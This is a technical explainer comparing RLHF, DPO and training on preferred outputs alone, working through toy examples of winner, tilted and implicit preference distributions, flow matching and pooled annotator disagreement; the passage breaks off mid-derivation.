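# Training a generative model on preferred outputs instead of optimising a reward model

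## What is replaced when a model is trained on preferred outputs

A generative model is a neural network that produces text, images, robot movements or other outputs by sampling from a probability distribution learned from examples. Preference training later shifts that distribution toward outputs that people, or another model acting as judge, have marked as better. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train a second network, the reward model, to score outputs, and then train the generative model to produce outputs that score well. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) credits the technique with the success of ChatGPT. Other methods leave out the score, the reinforcement learning, or both. The simplest trains the generative model on the preferred outputs with the same loss used in its original training.

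The easiest way to see what changes is to follow one judgement through each method. Suppose somebody asks a language model why the sky is blue. The model writes two answers: A is two clear sentences, B is a correct but rambling page. An annotator prefers A. The prompt $x$, the winner $y_w$ and the loser $y_l$ together make a preference pair. The model that wrote the answers, before any preference training, is the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. To have some numbers to work with, pretend that it can give only these two answers, A with probability 0.25 and B with probability 0.75. (A real model has astronomically many answers available, which will matter below.)

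The labels and the answers can also come from other sources. Lambert reports that, for the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, developers took the preferred answers from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion.

### The pair in RLHF

The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with one extra layer on top, which outputs a single number $r(x,y)$. To fit it, a developer needs some assumption that connects scores to verdicts. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their scores:

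$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, A wins 50% of the time. If A's score is higher by 1, it wins 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, it wins 95% of the time. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between the scores.

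Developers then fit the network by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the recorded preferences most probable. They do this by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs. The loss for a pair is 0.31 if the network scores the preferred output $y_w$ one point above $y_l$, and 1.31 if it scores it one point below.

In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) assume that annotators carry an implicit distribution over answers and choose between two answers in proportion to it, which is the Bradley–Terry rule. They prove that the reward model's loss then reaches its minimum exactly when $e^{r}$ is proportional to that distribution. The reward model is therefore already most of a generative model and lacks only the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. In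 a one-dimensional test with 32,768 simulated comparisons, a small network recovered the two-humped distribution behind the choices. The proof depends on annotators following the assumed rule. Where the real rule differed, Dumoulin and colleagues found badly tuned models, and they suspect that annotators with diverse views would cause this problem.

With the reward model in hand, the developer trains the generator $\pi$ to solve

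$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

averaged over prompts. The KL divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another and is zero only when they coincide. A large $\beta$ keeps the generator near the reference model, and a small one lets it chase the score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the reasons for having the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the outputs it was fitted on, and without a tether the generator can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

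Reinforcement learning is used because text is discrete, so a sampled word can't be changed by a small amount to measure the effect on the score. The generator writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the update changes the answer's log-probability in proportion to the score minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. The penalty is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the current generator to its probability under the reference model.

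Outputs sampled this way, from the model in training or a very recent copy of it, are on-policy data. At this stage the generator learns from these new answers, which humans may never have read. The original annotated pairs influence it only through the reward model they were used to train. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, which Lambert treats as the canonical recipe, used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and another 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

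The objective has an exact optimum, often called the tilted distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. If A scores one point above B and $\beta = 1$, the relative weights are $0.25 \times e \approx 0.68$ for A and $0.75$ for B, so A's probability rises from 25% to 48%. It would rise to 71% at $\beta = 0.5$ and to more than 99.9% at $\beta = 0.1$.

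This is the optimum because the objective can be rewritten in terms of $\pi^*$ as $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Only the first term depends on $\pi$, and it is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$. So RLHF is also a way of imitating a distribution. But nobody can sample from this distribution directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which has two terms in the toy case and too many to compute in a real one.

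### The same pair in DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model by rearranging the formula for the optimal model $\pi^*$ to give the reward. The reward then equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under $\pi^*$ to its probability under the reference model, plus $\beta \log Z(x)$, which is the same for every answer to a given prompt.

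The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels. Rafailov and colleagues put what remains into the reward model's own loss, with the generator in training in place of $\pi^*$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

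At the start of training, the generator equals the reference model, so both ratios are 1 and the loss on the sky pair is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Each update raises the log-probability of A and lowers that of B, with a weight that is large when the implied reward is higher for B than for A, and shrinks once A's is higher. In the paper's experiments, the language model could degenerate without this weight. If annotators prefer A 73% of the time and $\beta = 1$, the average loss is lowest when the two scaled log-ratios differ by 1, which happens when A has probability 48%, the same as under RLHF.

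DPO therefore needs no sampling during training and no second network to score the outputs, though it does need the frozen reference model. It keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption and a reward, now written in terms of the generator's own likelihoods. If the data contain only one verdict on a pair, and A won, the likelihood keeps improving as the gap between the scores grows without limit, and no value of $\beta$ can offset an infinite gap. *Preference Alignment with Flow Matching* (2024) uses this to argue against the rewards in both RLHF and DPO, since a dataset rarely holds more than a few verdicts on any one pair of answers. The argument applies to the exact minimum, and training usually stops well short of that. Lambert notes that developers commonly give a reward model only one pass over the data to avoid this problem.

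### The same pair in plain training

The third treatment is positive-only fine-tuning. The developer throws B away and minimises

$$-\log \pi(y_w \mid x) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi\big(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}\big),$$

which is ordinary next-word prediction on answer A, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. There is no score, no Bradley–Terry assumption and no $\beta$. The reference model supplies the starting weights and then drops out. This step even turns up inside DPO: when the model that generated a dataset is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues build a stand-in reference model by fitting the preferred answers.

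Training only on preferred outputs also discards the rejected answer B, and with it the information about what made A better. The training text is the same whether B was a rambling page or a blank one. The developer also loses control over the target distribution. If many pairs of answers are drawn from the toy reference model and annotators prefer A to B 73% of the time, A makes up about 34% of the winners, with each pair of identical answers contributing one copy. Maximum likelihood training on the winners converges to that 34%, compared with 48% for the tilted distribution at $\beta = 1$, and the developer has no parameter to adjust if they want a higher share.

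Lambert is sceptical of similar shortcuts. He says that in the years after ChatGPT, many papers claimed to approximate RLHF with a limited amount of instruction fine-tuning, but later work repeatedly found the preference stage worthwhile. His conclusion may not apply here, because fine-tuning on demonstrations is related to, but different from, training on the outputs that win comparisons between the model's own responses.

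Underneath the difference between RLHF and plain training lies a difference in which way round the KL divergence goes. For a target distribution $p$ and a model $\pi$,

$$\text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\!\left[\log \frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}\right], \qquad \text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}\right].$$

Forward KL averages over samples from the target. Its $\log p(y)$ term does not depend on the model, so minimising forward KL is equivalent to maximum likelihood and needs only a fixed set of target samples, with no scorer or sampling loop. Reverse KL averages over the model's own samples, so training needs on-policy data and a way to score each new sample. RLHF needs both because it minimises the reverse KL to the tilted distribution.

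The two directions of KL divergence also penalise different mistakes. If the target splits its mass evenly between two styles of answer and the model uses the first style 99% of the time, the forward KL is 1.61 and the reverse KL is 0.64. If the model stops using the second style altogether, the forward KL becomes infinite, but the reverse KL rises only to 0.69 because it is averaged over the model's own outputs, which no longer include that style. A model flexible enough to match the target exactly would reach the same result with either direction, but real models have limited capacity and data, so the results can differ.

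### When the output is a point in space

Images and robot actions are lists of numbers, and many models of such data do not provide a likelihood that a developer can evaluate without heavy computation. They learn instead by flow matching, which Lipman, Chen and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* as a way to train a network to turn samples from one distribution into samples from another.

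Start with two numbers. A point sits at 1 at time 0 and must reach 3 at time 1, moving in a straight line at constant speed. Its velocity is $3 - 1 = 2$ throughout, and at half time it is at 2. In general, for a source point $X_0$ and a target point $X_1$,

$$X_t = (1-t)X_0 + tX_1, \qquad \text{velocity} = X_1 - X_0.$$

The network $v$ receives a position and a time and has to predict the velocity. Training is plain regression on the squared error:

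$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\| v(X_t, t) - (X_1 - X_0) \big\|^2$$

Each training step draws a source point (usually random noise), a data point and a random time, computes the position at that time on the line between the two points, and corrects the network's prediction. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (Lipman, Havasi and colleagues, 2024) includes a complete example with a training loop of about ten lines. The loop runs 10,000 steps, on 256 points each, and the network learns to turn noise into two interlocking crescents.

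To generate something new, draw a fresh source point and follow the predicted velocities, that is, solve the differential equation $dx/dt = v(x,t)$ from time 0 to time 1. The simplest solver, Euler's method, repeatedly moves the point by the current velocity times a small time step. With a velocity of 2 and steps of a quarter, the point goes from 1 to 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3. (Readers of the literature should watch the clock. Many papers, *Accelerating Rectified Flow Models via Trajectory-Aware Caching* (2026) among them, put the data at time 0 and the noise at time 1, so that the signs flip.)

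With many pairs, the lines cross. A pair running from 1 to 3 and another running from 3 to 1 both pass through 2 at half time, with velocities $2$ and $-2$. The network sees only the position and the time, so it minimises squared error by predicting the average, 0. Lipman, Chen and colleagues proved that such averages still carry the whole source distribution onto the whole target distribution, because the loss on individual pairs has the same gradients as the intended loss on the full distributions, which nobody can compute. Because of the averaging, the learned field bends even though every training line is straight, as *Isokinetic Flow Matching for Pathwise Straightening of Generative Flows* (2026) explains. Sampling therefore takes several steps instead of one.

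Preference training barely changes the method. If $X_1$ is drawn only from the preferred images, the same regression becomes positive-only fine-tuning. *FlowCPO* (Han, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under some regularity conditions, the flow matching loss plus a constant is an upper bound on the model's average negative log-likelihood, so reducing the loss also lowers an upper bound on the forward KL. The source can be noise or any other distribution that a developer can sample from, including the distribution of dispreferred outputs.

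### What each method does with the data

The methods are easiest to sort by how they treat the preferred and rejected outputs in a preference pair. In the table, "reward model" means a separate network or checker that scores outputs.

| Method | Dispreferred outputs | Reward model | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Help to fit the reward model | Yes | Yes |
| Imitating winners, labels from people | Discarded | No | No |
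| Imitating winners, chosen by a scorer | Discarded | Yes, to choose the data | No |
| Learning from winners and losers, as in DPO | Enter the loss | No | No |
| Transporting losers toward winners | Serve as starting points | No | No |
| Repeating any of these | As in the method repeated | Often, to judge new samples | No |

The methods in the third row avoid reinforcement learning but still need a scorer, either a reward model or a checker, so claims that they remove the reward model need some care. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the developer samples several answers per prompt from the current model, keeps those that the scorer rates best, and trains on them with the ordinary loss. Reward-weighted fine-tuning keeps all the samples and multiplies each one's loss by a weight that grows with its reward. In both methods, a flaw in the scorer affects the generator through the selection or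 weighting of the training data.

Methods that learn from winners and losers differ mostly in how the losers enter. DPO sets the two likelihoods against each other. Chain of Hindsight, an earlier method that Dumoulin and colleagues summarise, writes both answers into one training text, each behind a prefix that marks it as good or bad, and then asks for new answers behind the good prefix. FlowCPO fits a pair of linked velocity fields, one to the preferred images and one to the dispreferred. RLHF turns out to have losers in it too. Han and colleagues show that maximising expected reward amounts, up to scale and a constant, to minimising

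$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^+) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^-),$$

where $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ are the reference distribution conditioned on an output being preferred or dispreferred. The generator moves toward the one and away from the other, and both terms average over its own samples. The penalty for leaving the reference model comes on top.

*Preference Alignment with Flow Matching* introduces Preference Flow Matching, which keeps the reference model frozen and uses a separate velocity field to move its outputs toward the preferred ones.

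Any of these methods can be repeated in rounds, with each round training on fresh judgements of the latest model's outputs. This keeps the data close to on-policy without a reinforcement learning algorithm, but a person or an automated judge has to assess every new batch. Developers also mix the approaches. Lambert describes how the makers of DeepSeek R1, a 2025 reasoning model, ran reinforcement learning almost to convergence, used rejection sampling to build a set of about 800,000 training examples from the resulting model's outputs, fine-tuned on those with the ordinary loss, and then returned to reinforcement learning.

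## Deciding which distribution the model should imitate

Maximum likelihood training copies the distribution its examples came from, so a developer who wants to train on preferred outputs must first choose that distribution. "What people prefer" could mean the winner distribution, which is the distribution of outputs that won comparisons. It could also mean the tilted distribution, which RLHF and DPO aim for, or a distribution that annotators supposedly have in mind and that doesn't depend on the reference model. These three differ even with unlimited data and a network flexible enough to fit any distribution.

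### One set of preferences, three targets

This example returns to the question of why the sky is blue, with a third answer and new numbers. A is still the clear answer and B the rambling one, while C is short and wrong. The reference model gives A with probability 0.2, B with 0.3 and C with 0.5. Annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the exponentials of the rewards for A, B and C, which we call weights, are 4, 2 and 1. An answer's chance of winning a comparison is its weight divided by the sum of the two weights, so A beats B with probability 4/6, A beats C with probability 4/5, and B beats C with probability 2/3.

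To produce a preference pair, the reference model writes two answers independently and an annotator picks one. How often does A win against whatever the model happens to write next to it? Call this the average win rate, $w$, and count a pair of identical answers as half a win:

$$w(A) = 0.2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0.3 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.5 \times \tfrac{4}{5} = 0.70$$

The same sum gives 0.55 for B and 0.39 for C. Since an answer can win from either position in the pair, the winner distribution $p_w$ and the loser distribution $p_l$ are

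$$p_w(y) = 2\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,w(y), \qquad p_l(y) = 2\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\big(1 - w(y)\big).$$

A makes up $2 \times 0.2 \times 0.70 = 0.28$ of the winners and $2 \times 0.2 \times 0.30 = 0.12$ of the losers.

At $\beta = 1$, the tilted distribution multiplies each reference probability by its weight. The products are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and dividing them by their sum, 1.9, gives the probabilities. The implicit preference distribution ignores the reference probabilities and divides each weight by 7, the sum of the weights.

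| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Weight, exp(reward) | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Average win rate | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Winner distribution | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Loser distribution | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Tilted distribution, β = 1 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Implicit preference distribution | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.14 |

The wrong answer, C, loses 61% of its comparisons but appears so often that it still has more wins than A or B. A model that perfectly imitated the winners would therefore still give C more often than any other answer, though the rate would fall from 50% to 39%.

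The distributions of winners and losers must also average to the reference model's distribution, because every pair contributes one winner and one loser, both sampled from that model. For A, the average is $(0.28 + 0.12)/2 = 0.20$. This no longer holds when the two outputs come from different models. In the Olmo 3 data mentioned earlier, the winners are the larger model's answers, so none of the formulas above apply.

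### The objective that the winners solve

Training on winners looks as though it maximises nothing but likelihood. *Preference Alignment with Flow Matching* contains a proof that the winner distribution also solves a problem with the same shape as the RLHF objective:

$$p_w = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log w(y)\big] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The proof merges the two terms into a single average, as in the earlier derivation of the tilted distribution:

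$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,w(y)}{\pi(y)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p_w) + \log Z, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,w(y)$$

The product $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,w(y)$ equals $Z$ times the winner distribution $p_w(y)$, so the maximum is at $\pi = p_w$. The constant $Z$ is always one half because it is the reference model's average win rate against itself.

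In the example, the winner distribution reaches the maximum, $\log \tfrac{1}{2} \approx -0.693$. Staying at the reference model gives $-0.721$. Always answering A gives $-1.97$, because the penalty of $\log 5 \approx 1.61$ for never answering B or C is much larger than the gain from a higher win rate.

The winner distribution is therefore also a tilted distribution, with $\log w$ as the reward and $\beta = 1$. It differs from the RLHF target in its reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two rewards equals the log-odds of the win, $\log \frac{P}{1-P}$, so maximising expected reward is the same as maximising the average log-odds of beating a reference sample. The winner objective instead averages the win probabilities before taking the logarithm, which compresses the differences between rewards. A's advantage over C is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ in the RLHF reward but only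 $\log(0.70/0.39) \approx 0.58$ in the winner reward.

The proof doesn't use the Bradley–Terry model, so the winner distribution would still exist and solve the same problem even if annotators had circular preferences, favouring A over B, B over C and C over A. A single reward per answer can't represent these preferences.

### How far one comparison can move the model

An answer can win only if the reference model produces it at least once in two tries. If its reference probability is $p$, the chance of that is $1 - (1-p)^2$, which is less than $2p$. One round of selection therefore at most doubles any answer's probability. If the reference model produces an excellent answer once in a million tries, that answer will make up at most two in a million of the winners, even if every annotator prefers it to everything else.

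An output's share of the winners also has a lower limit, because the output wins whenever the model produces it for both sides of a comparison. C has reference probability 0.5, so it makes up at least 25% of the winners even if annotators always prefer the alternative. The same is true of any class of outputs, so if half of what a model writes is wrong, at least a quarter of its "preferred" outputs are wrong too.

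The tilted distribution has no ceiling of this kind. Lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.1 in the example raises A from 42% to 99.9%.

But the ceiling is an advantage when annotators are unanimous. Suppose everybody always prefers A to B and B to C. The average win rates become 0.90, 0.65 and 0.25, and the winner distribution becomes 0.36, 0.39 and 0.25, so all three outputs keep substantial probability. $\log w$ cannot exceed zero, whereas the log-odds of a certain win are infinite, so the RLHF and DPO optimum puts all its probability on A whatever the value of $\beta$.

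The difference also appears when verdicts are nearly unanimous. If A beats B 99% of the time and B beats C 99% of the time (weights of 10,000, 100 and 1), the tilted distribution at $\beta = 1$ gives A 98.5%, while A's share of the winners stays at 36%. A pair with only one verdict, which was a problem for RLHF and DPO earlier, adds one training example to the winner data. This only describes the target, however, and a large network can still memorise a small set of winners.

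The drawback is that $\beta$ is fixed at 1, so a developer can't choose a sharper target or one closer to the reference model. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) avoids the infinities and keeps $\beta$ adjustable. According to *Preference Alignment with Flow Matching*, it replaces the log-odds with the win probability itself, so the target is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{w(y)/\beta}$. In the example, this gives A a probability of 24% at $\beta = 1$ and 69% at $\beta = 0.1$. However, of these targets, an ordinary preference dataset contains samples only from the winner distribution, and anything sharper requires weights, a different loss or further rounds of selection.

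### Showing annotators more than two candidates

A larger set of candidates also sharpens the winners. Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2024), in *Preferential Normalizing Flows*, studied annotators who pick the best of $k$ candidates. Their aim was to learn an expert's beliefs as a probability density $p$ by asking which of several possibilities the expert finds most likely. They model the expert's choice as the highest value of $\log p$ plus random noise, with a number $s$ that says how precise the expert is. If the candidates come from a density $\lambda$ and the noise follows an exponential distribution, then the density of the winners approaches

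$$\frac{\lambda(y)\,p(y)^s}{\int \lambda(y')\,p(y')^s\,dy'}$$

as $k$ grows. Put the reference model in the place of $\lambda$ and the exponential of the reward in the place of $p$, and this is the tilted distribution with $\beta = 1/s$. So the winner distribution and the tilted distribution are the two ends of one scale: the best of two candidates at one end, the best of very many at the other.

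The three-answer example behaves the same way if annotators pick each candidate with probability proportional to its weight. With two candidates, the answers win with probabilities 0.28, 0.33 and 0.39. With three, the probabilities are 0.32, 0.33 and 0.35, and as the number of candidates grows they approach 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26. The upper limit on an answer's probability of winning also rises, from twice its reference probability with two candidates to $k$ times with $k$ candidates.

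How quickly the distribution of winners approaches the belief as candidates are added depends on the problem. Mikkola and colleagues plotted a case with a bell-shaped belief and evenly spread candidates. With ten candidates to choose from, the distribution of winners was already very close to the belief. With only two, it was much flatter, roughly the belief raised to the power 1/5 and normalised. However, someone has to read all ten candidates to pick each winner.

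### The annotator's implicit distribution

The remaining target is the implicit distribution $p^*$ that annotators would have if they chose between outputs in proportion to it, and it leaves out the reference model. In mathematical psychology, this assumption about how people choose is called the Luce choice rule. It is the Bradley–Terry formula with $p^*$ in place of the exponential of the reward. Dumoulin and colleagues describe how, in 2007, Sanborn and Griffiths used the rule in a sampling algorithm where a person repeatedly accepted or rejected a proposed item. If people follow the Luce rule, the sequence of items eventually becomes a sample from their implicit distribution.

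The earlier theorem that a reward model can be read as a density has a short proof. The reward model's loss is smallest when its predicted probability matches the annotator's for every pair. Two sets of Bradley–Terry scores give the same predictions on every pair only if they differ by a constant, so $r(y) = \log p^*(y) + \text{constant}$. Besides the Luce rule, the theorem assumes that every pair of outputs has some chance of being sampled and that there is enough data to reach the minimum.

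Dumoulin and colleagues note a simple way to get rid of the unknown constant. Let the reward be the log-probability of the generator being trained, $r(y) = \log \pi(y)$. A generator's probabilities sum to one by construction, which leaves no room for a constant. The loss for one pair becomes

$$-\log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_w) + \pi(y_l)},$$

and at its minimum $\pi = p^*$. In the example, the generator would end at 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14 whatever the reference probabilities were.

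DPO's loss differs from this one by the reference model in the denominators and the factor $\beta$. Dumoulin and colleagues show that if annotators follow the Luce rule, DPO converges to a distribution proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p^*(y)^{1/\beta}$, which is the tilted distribution again. They checked this on a one-dimensional problem with $\beta$ at 1, 4 and 16, and the trained models matched the predicted curves. But annotators might instead judge how much each output improves on what the reference model would normally write, discounting fluency that both outputs share. Under that assumption, the same DPO model is the annotator's distribution $p^*$. The verdicts and the trained model are the same under both assumptions, so it's impossible to tell from pairwise data which one is right.

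*Beyond RLHF* (2025) extends the case for an implicit target. It assumes that there is an ideal language model $\pi^*$ and that annotators choose between outputs in proportion to $\pi^*(y)^\gamma$, with $\gamma$ usually between 0 and 1. This is partly motivated by a problem with the tilted distribution. A penalty that pulls a model towards its starting point normally fades as data accumulate, but if $\beta$ fades to zero in RLHF, the optimal model always gives the single highest-scoring answer, which makes it useless as a language model. Keeping $\beta$ positive avoids this, but the penalty then interferes with learning no matter how much data there is. Defining the target distribution in advance removes the dilemma, and the paper proves that its training objectives converge to that target. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) adopts the same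 view and calls it a stricter notion of alignment, since a model can get a high average reward even if it has collapsed onto a few answers.

The complaint is fair if the reference model is only a convenient starting point, but weaker if the model captures information that annotators' choices don't express, such as what fluent text looks like. If we add a thousand strings of gibberish to the example, each with a weight of 0.01, A loses to any one of them about once in 400 comparisons. The strings have a total weight of 10, against 7 for the three real answers, so the implicit distribution would produce gibberish 59% of the time. The tilted distribution barely changes, because the reference model almost never writes those strings. With real text, the number of bad strings is astronomical, so an annotator's error rate would have to be far below any human's for their choices to define a sensible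 distribution.

Length causes a related problem. Every extra token multiplies a text's probability by a number below one, so long texts have tiny probabilities even under a model that generates only long texts. Dumoulin and colleagues built a simulated annotator from a language model trained only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens. Under the plain Luce rule, the annotator preferred sentences of at most 20 tokens to sentences of at least 30 about 97% of the time, although the language model would hardly ever generate such a short sentence. When they corrected for length by raising each sentence's probability to the power of one over its number of tokens, the figure fell to 5%.

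### Annotators who disagree

The Luce rule describes one person's choices, but datasets usually pool choices from many people. Dumoulin and colleagues call the error that results from applying the rule to pooled data "annotator misspecification". In their first example, one annotator likes iced coffee and another likes hot coffee. Each simulated comparison is between two coffees at random temperatures, and is judged by one of the two annotators, picked at random (the iced drinker 40% of the time). The data doesn't record which annotator chose. A model that assumes a single annotator then learns to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither annotator likes.

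A simplified version with three temperatures shows why. The hot drinker always ranks the coffees hot, lukewarm, iced, and the iced drinker always ranks them in the opposite order. In the pooled data, the hotter coffee wins 60% of the comparisons in each pair. Because no coffee loses by a wide margin, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives lukewarm coffee about a third of the probability. A fair mixture of the two people's favourites would be 60% hot, 40% iced and no lukewarm.

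The same thing happened with text. Dumoulin and colleagues trained three language models on sentences from a standard corpus: one on all lengths below 50 tokens, one on short sentences and one on long ones. The all-lengths model generated 32,768 pairs. In one dataset, either the short model or the long model, chosen at random, labelled each pair. In the other, a single annotator whose implicit distribution was an even mixture of the two labelled every pair. Both versions used the length correction. The generator produced both short and long sentences when trained on the single annotator's labels, as it should. When trained on the two annotators' labels, it produced many medium-length sentences, which neither annotator would often generate.

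They also tried a fix in which the model guesses which group each judgment came from. It separated the coffee drinkers without knowing who had made which choice, although the developer had to supply the number of groups. It failed on the sentences. Recording annotators' identities, or facts such as age and location that predict their tastes, would make the problem easier, but the paper does not test most of these suggestions.

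If all annotators see the same kinds of pairs, the pooled winner distribution is exactly the weighted average of their individual winner distributions, because average win rates are plain averages over annotators. This holds without assuming that all the preferences come from one annotator. But the pooled winners still include lukewarm coffee. If the reference model serves the three temperatures equally often, lukewarm makes up a third of the hot drinker's winners and a third of the iced drinker's, and therefore a third of the pooled winners. This happens because one comparison is too weak to remove an option that each person ranks second, not because the data are misread.

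### Recovering the target from the winners

If the winners are only a flattened version of what annotators prefer, it may be possible to undo the flattening. In the three-answer example, dividing the winner distribution by twice the reference probabilities gives the win rates 0.70, 0.55 and 0.39, and under the Bradley–Terry model only weights in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1 produce those win rates. *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami, 2025) shows how to undo the flattening for continuous outputs, which can't be listed one by one.

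They work with the gradient of the log-density, the arrow at each point that shows the direction in which probability rises fastest and how steeply it rises. (The literature calls it the score, which has nothing to do with a reward model's scores.) A diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into data in small steps, learns this arrow for the distribution it trains on. Training on winners gives the arrows of $p_w$. The paper proves that the arrows of the target density $p$ point in exactly the same directions and differ only in length:

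$$\nabla \log p(x) = \tau(x)\, \nabla \log p_w(x)$$

To see where $\tau$ comes from, suppose that the candidates are spread evenly over the space. Then the winner density is proportional to the average win rate. Write $\sigma$ for the chance that $x$ beats $x'$, which depends on $(\log p(x) - \log p(x'))/s$, where $s$ now measures how noisy the annotator is and equals 1 in the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The slope of the logistic function is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, so differentiating the logarithm of the average win rate and rearranging gives

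$$\tau(x) = s\,\frac{\int \sigma \, dx'}{\int \sigma(1-\sigma)\, dx'}.$$

The integrand in the denominator is always smaller than the one in the numerator, so $\tau$ is larger than $s$ everywhere. With $s = 1$, the target is steeper than the winner density at every point. The correction is mild for points that usually lose and large for points that almost always win, where the win rate is already close to 1 and can barely increase. Because the correction varies from point to point, raising the winner density to one fixed power, as the 2024 work does, can only approximate the target.

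A diffusion model trains on the pairs, with the loser hidden half of the time, so that it learns both the joint distribution of winners and losers and the distribution of winners alone. A second network learns the ratio $p(x')/p(x)$ from the verdicts. Together, the two networks estimate $\tau$ at any point. Sampling then starts from noise and takes many small steps along the lengthened arrows, adding a little fresh noise at each step. The second network's loss is the same as a reward model's, so this method, too, needs a reward model.

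Mikkola and colleagues tested it against their own earlier method on eight artificial densities in 2 to 16 dimensions, with 1,000 comparisons per dimension. On a two-dimensional crescent, the average distance probability would have to move to correct the estimate was 1.37 with the old method and 0.37 with the new one. The advantage shrank in higher dimensions. On a 16-dimensional bell curve the distance fell only from 5.50 to 5.00, and on a 10-dimensional mixture the new method did worse than the old one on a second measure, which compares the variables one at a time. In a test closer to real use, they asked the language model Claude 3 Haiku to compare descriptions of Californian houses. They used 220 answers to reconstruct a density whose shape resembled actual housing data on features such as income and number of rooms.

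None of this comes near the size of a text or image generator. The method also requires knowing the density that the candidates came from and the amount of noise in the choices. If annotators never erred, weights of 4, 2 and 1 would produce the same verdicts as weights of 100, 10 and 1, and Mikkola and colleagues prove in the 2024 paper that noiseless choices identify a density only up to a change that preserves the ranking. With noise, the verdicts determine $p^{1/s}$ but not the noise level $s$. If $s$ is 2 instead of 1, weights of 4, 2 and 1 become 16, 4 and 1, and the implicit distribution moves from 57% A to 76% A, though the verdicts stay the same. (The exponent $\gamma$ in *Beyond RLHF* is $1/s$.) The winner distribution can be learned without knowing $s$, because it only describes which outputs won.

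### Reward as a ratio of winners to losers

The winners alone don't reveal which answers are good, since the most common winner in the example is the wrong answer. The losers supply what is missing. Han and colleagues show that the reward can be written, up to scale and a constant for each prompt, as

$$r(y) = \log \frac{\pi^+(y)}{\pi^-(y)} + \text{constant},$$

where $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ are the distributions of preferred and dispreferred outputs. The reference probability appears in both and cancels. A high reward means that an output is more common among the preferred outputs than among the dispreferred ones, however rare it is overall.

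They derive this for labels on single outputs, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, where the chance of a thumbs-up is the logistic function of the reward. With the example's rewards, A gets a thumbs-up 80% of the time, B 67% and C 50%. A's ratio of preferred to dispreferred probability is then exactly four times C's, and B's is exactly twice C's, matching the weights.

For preference pairs the identity needs a small correction. Dividing the winner distribution by the loser distribution gives

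$$\log \frac{p_w(y)}{p_l(y)} = \log \frac{w(y)}{1 - w(y)},$$

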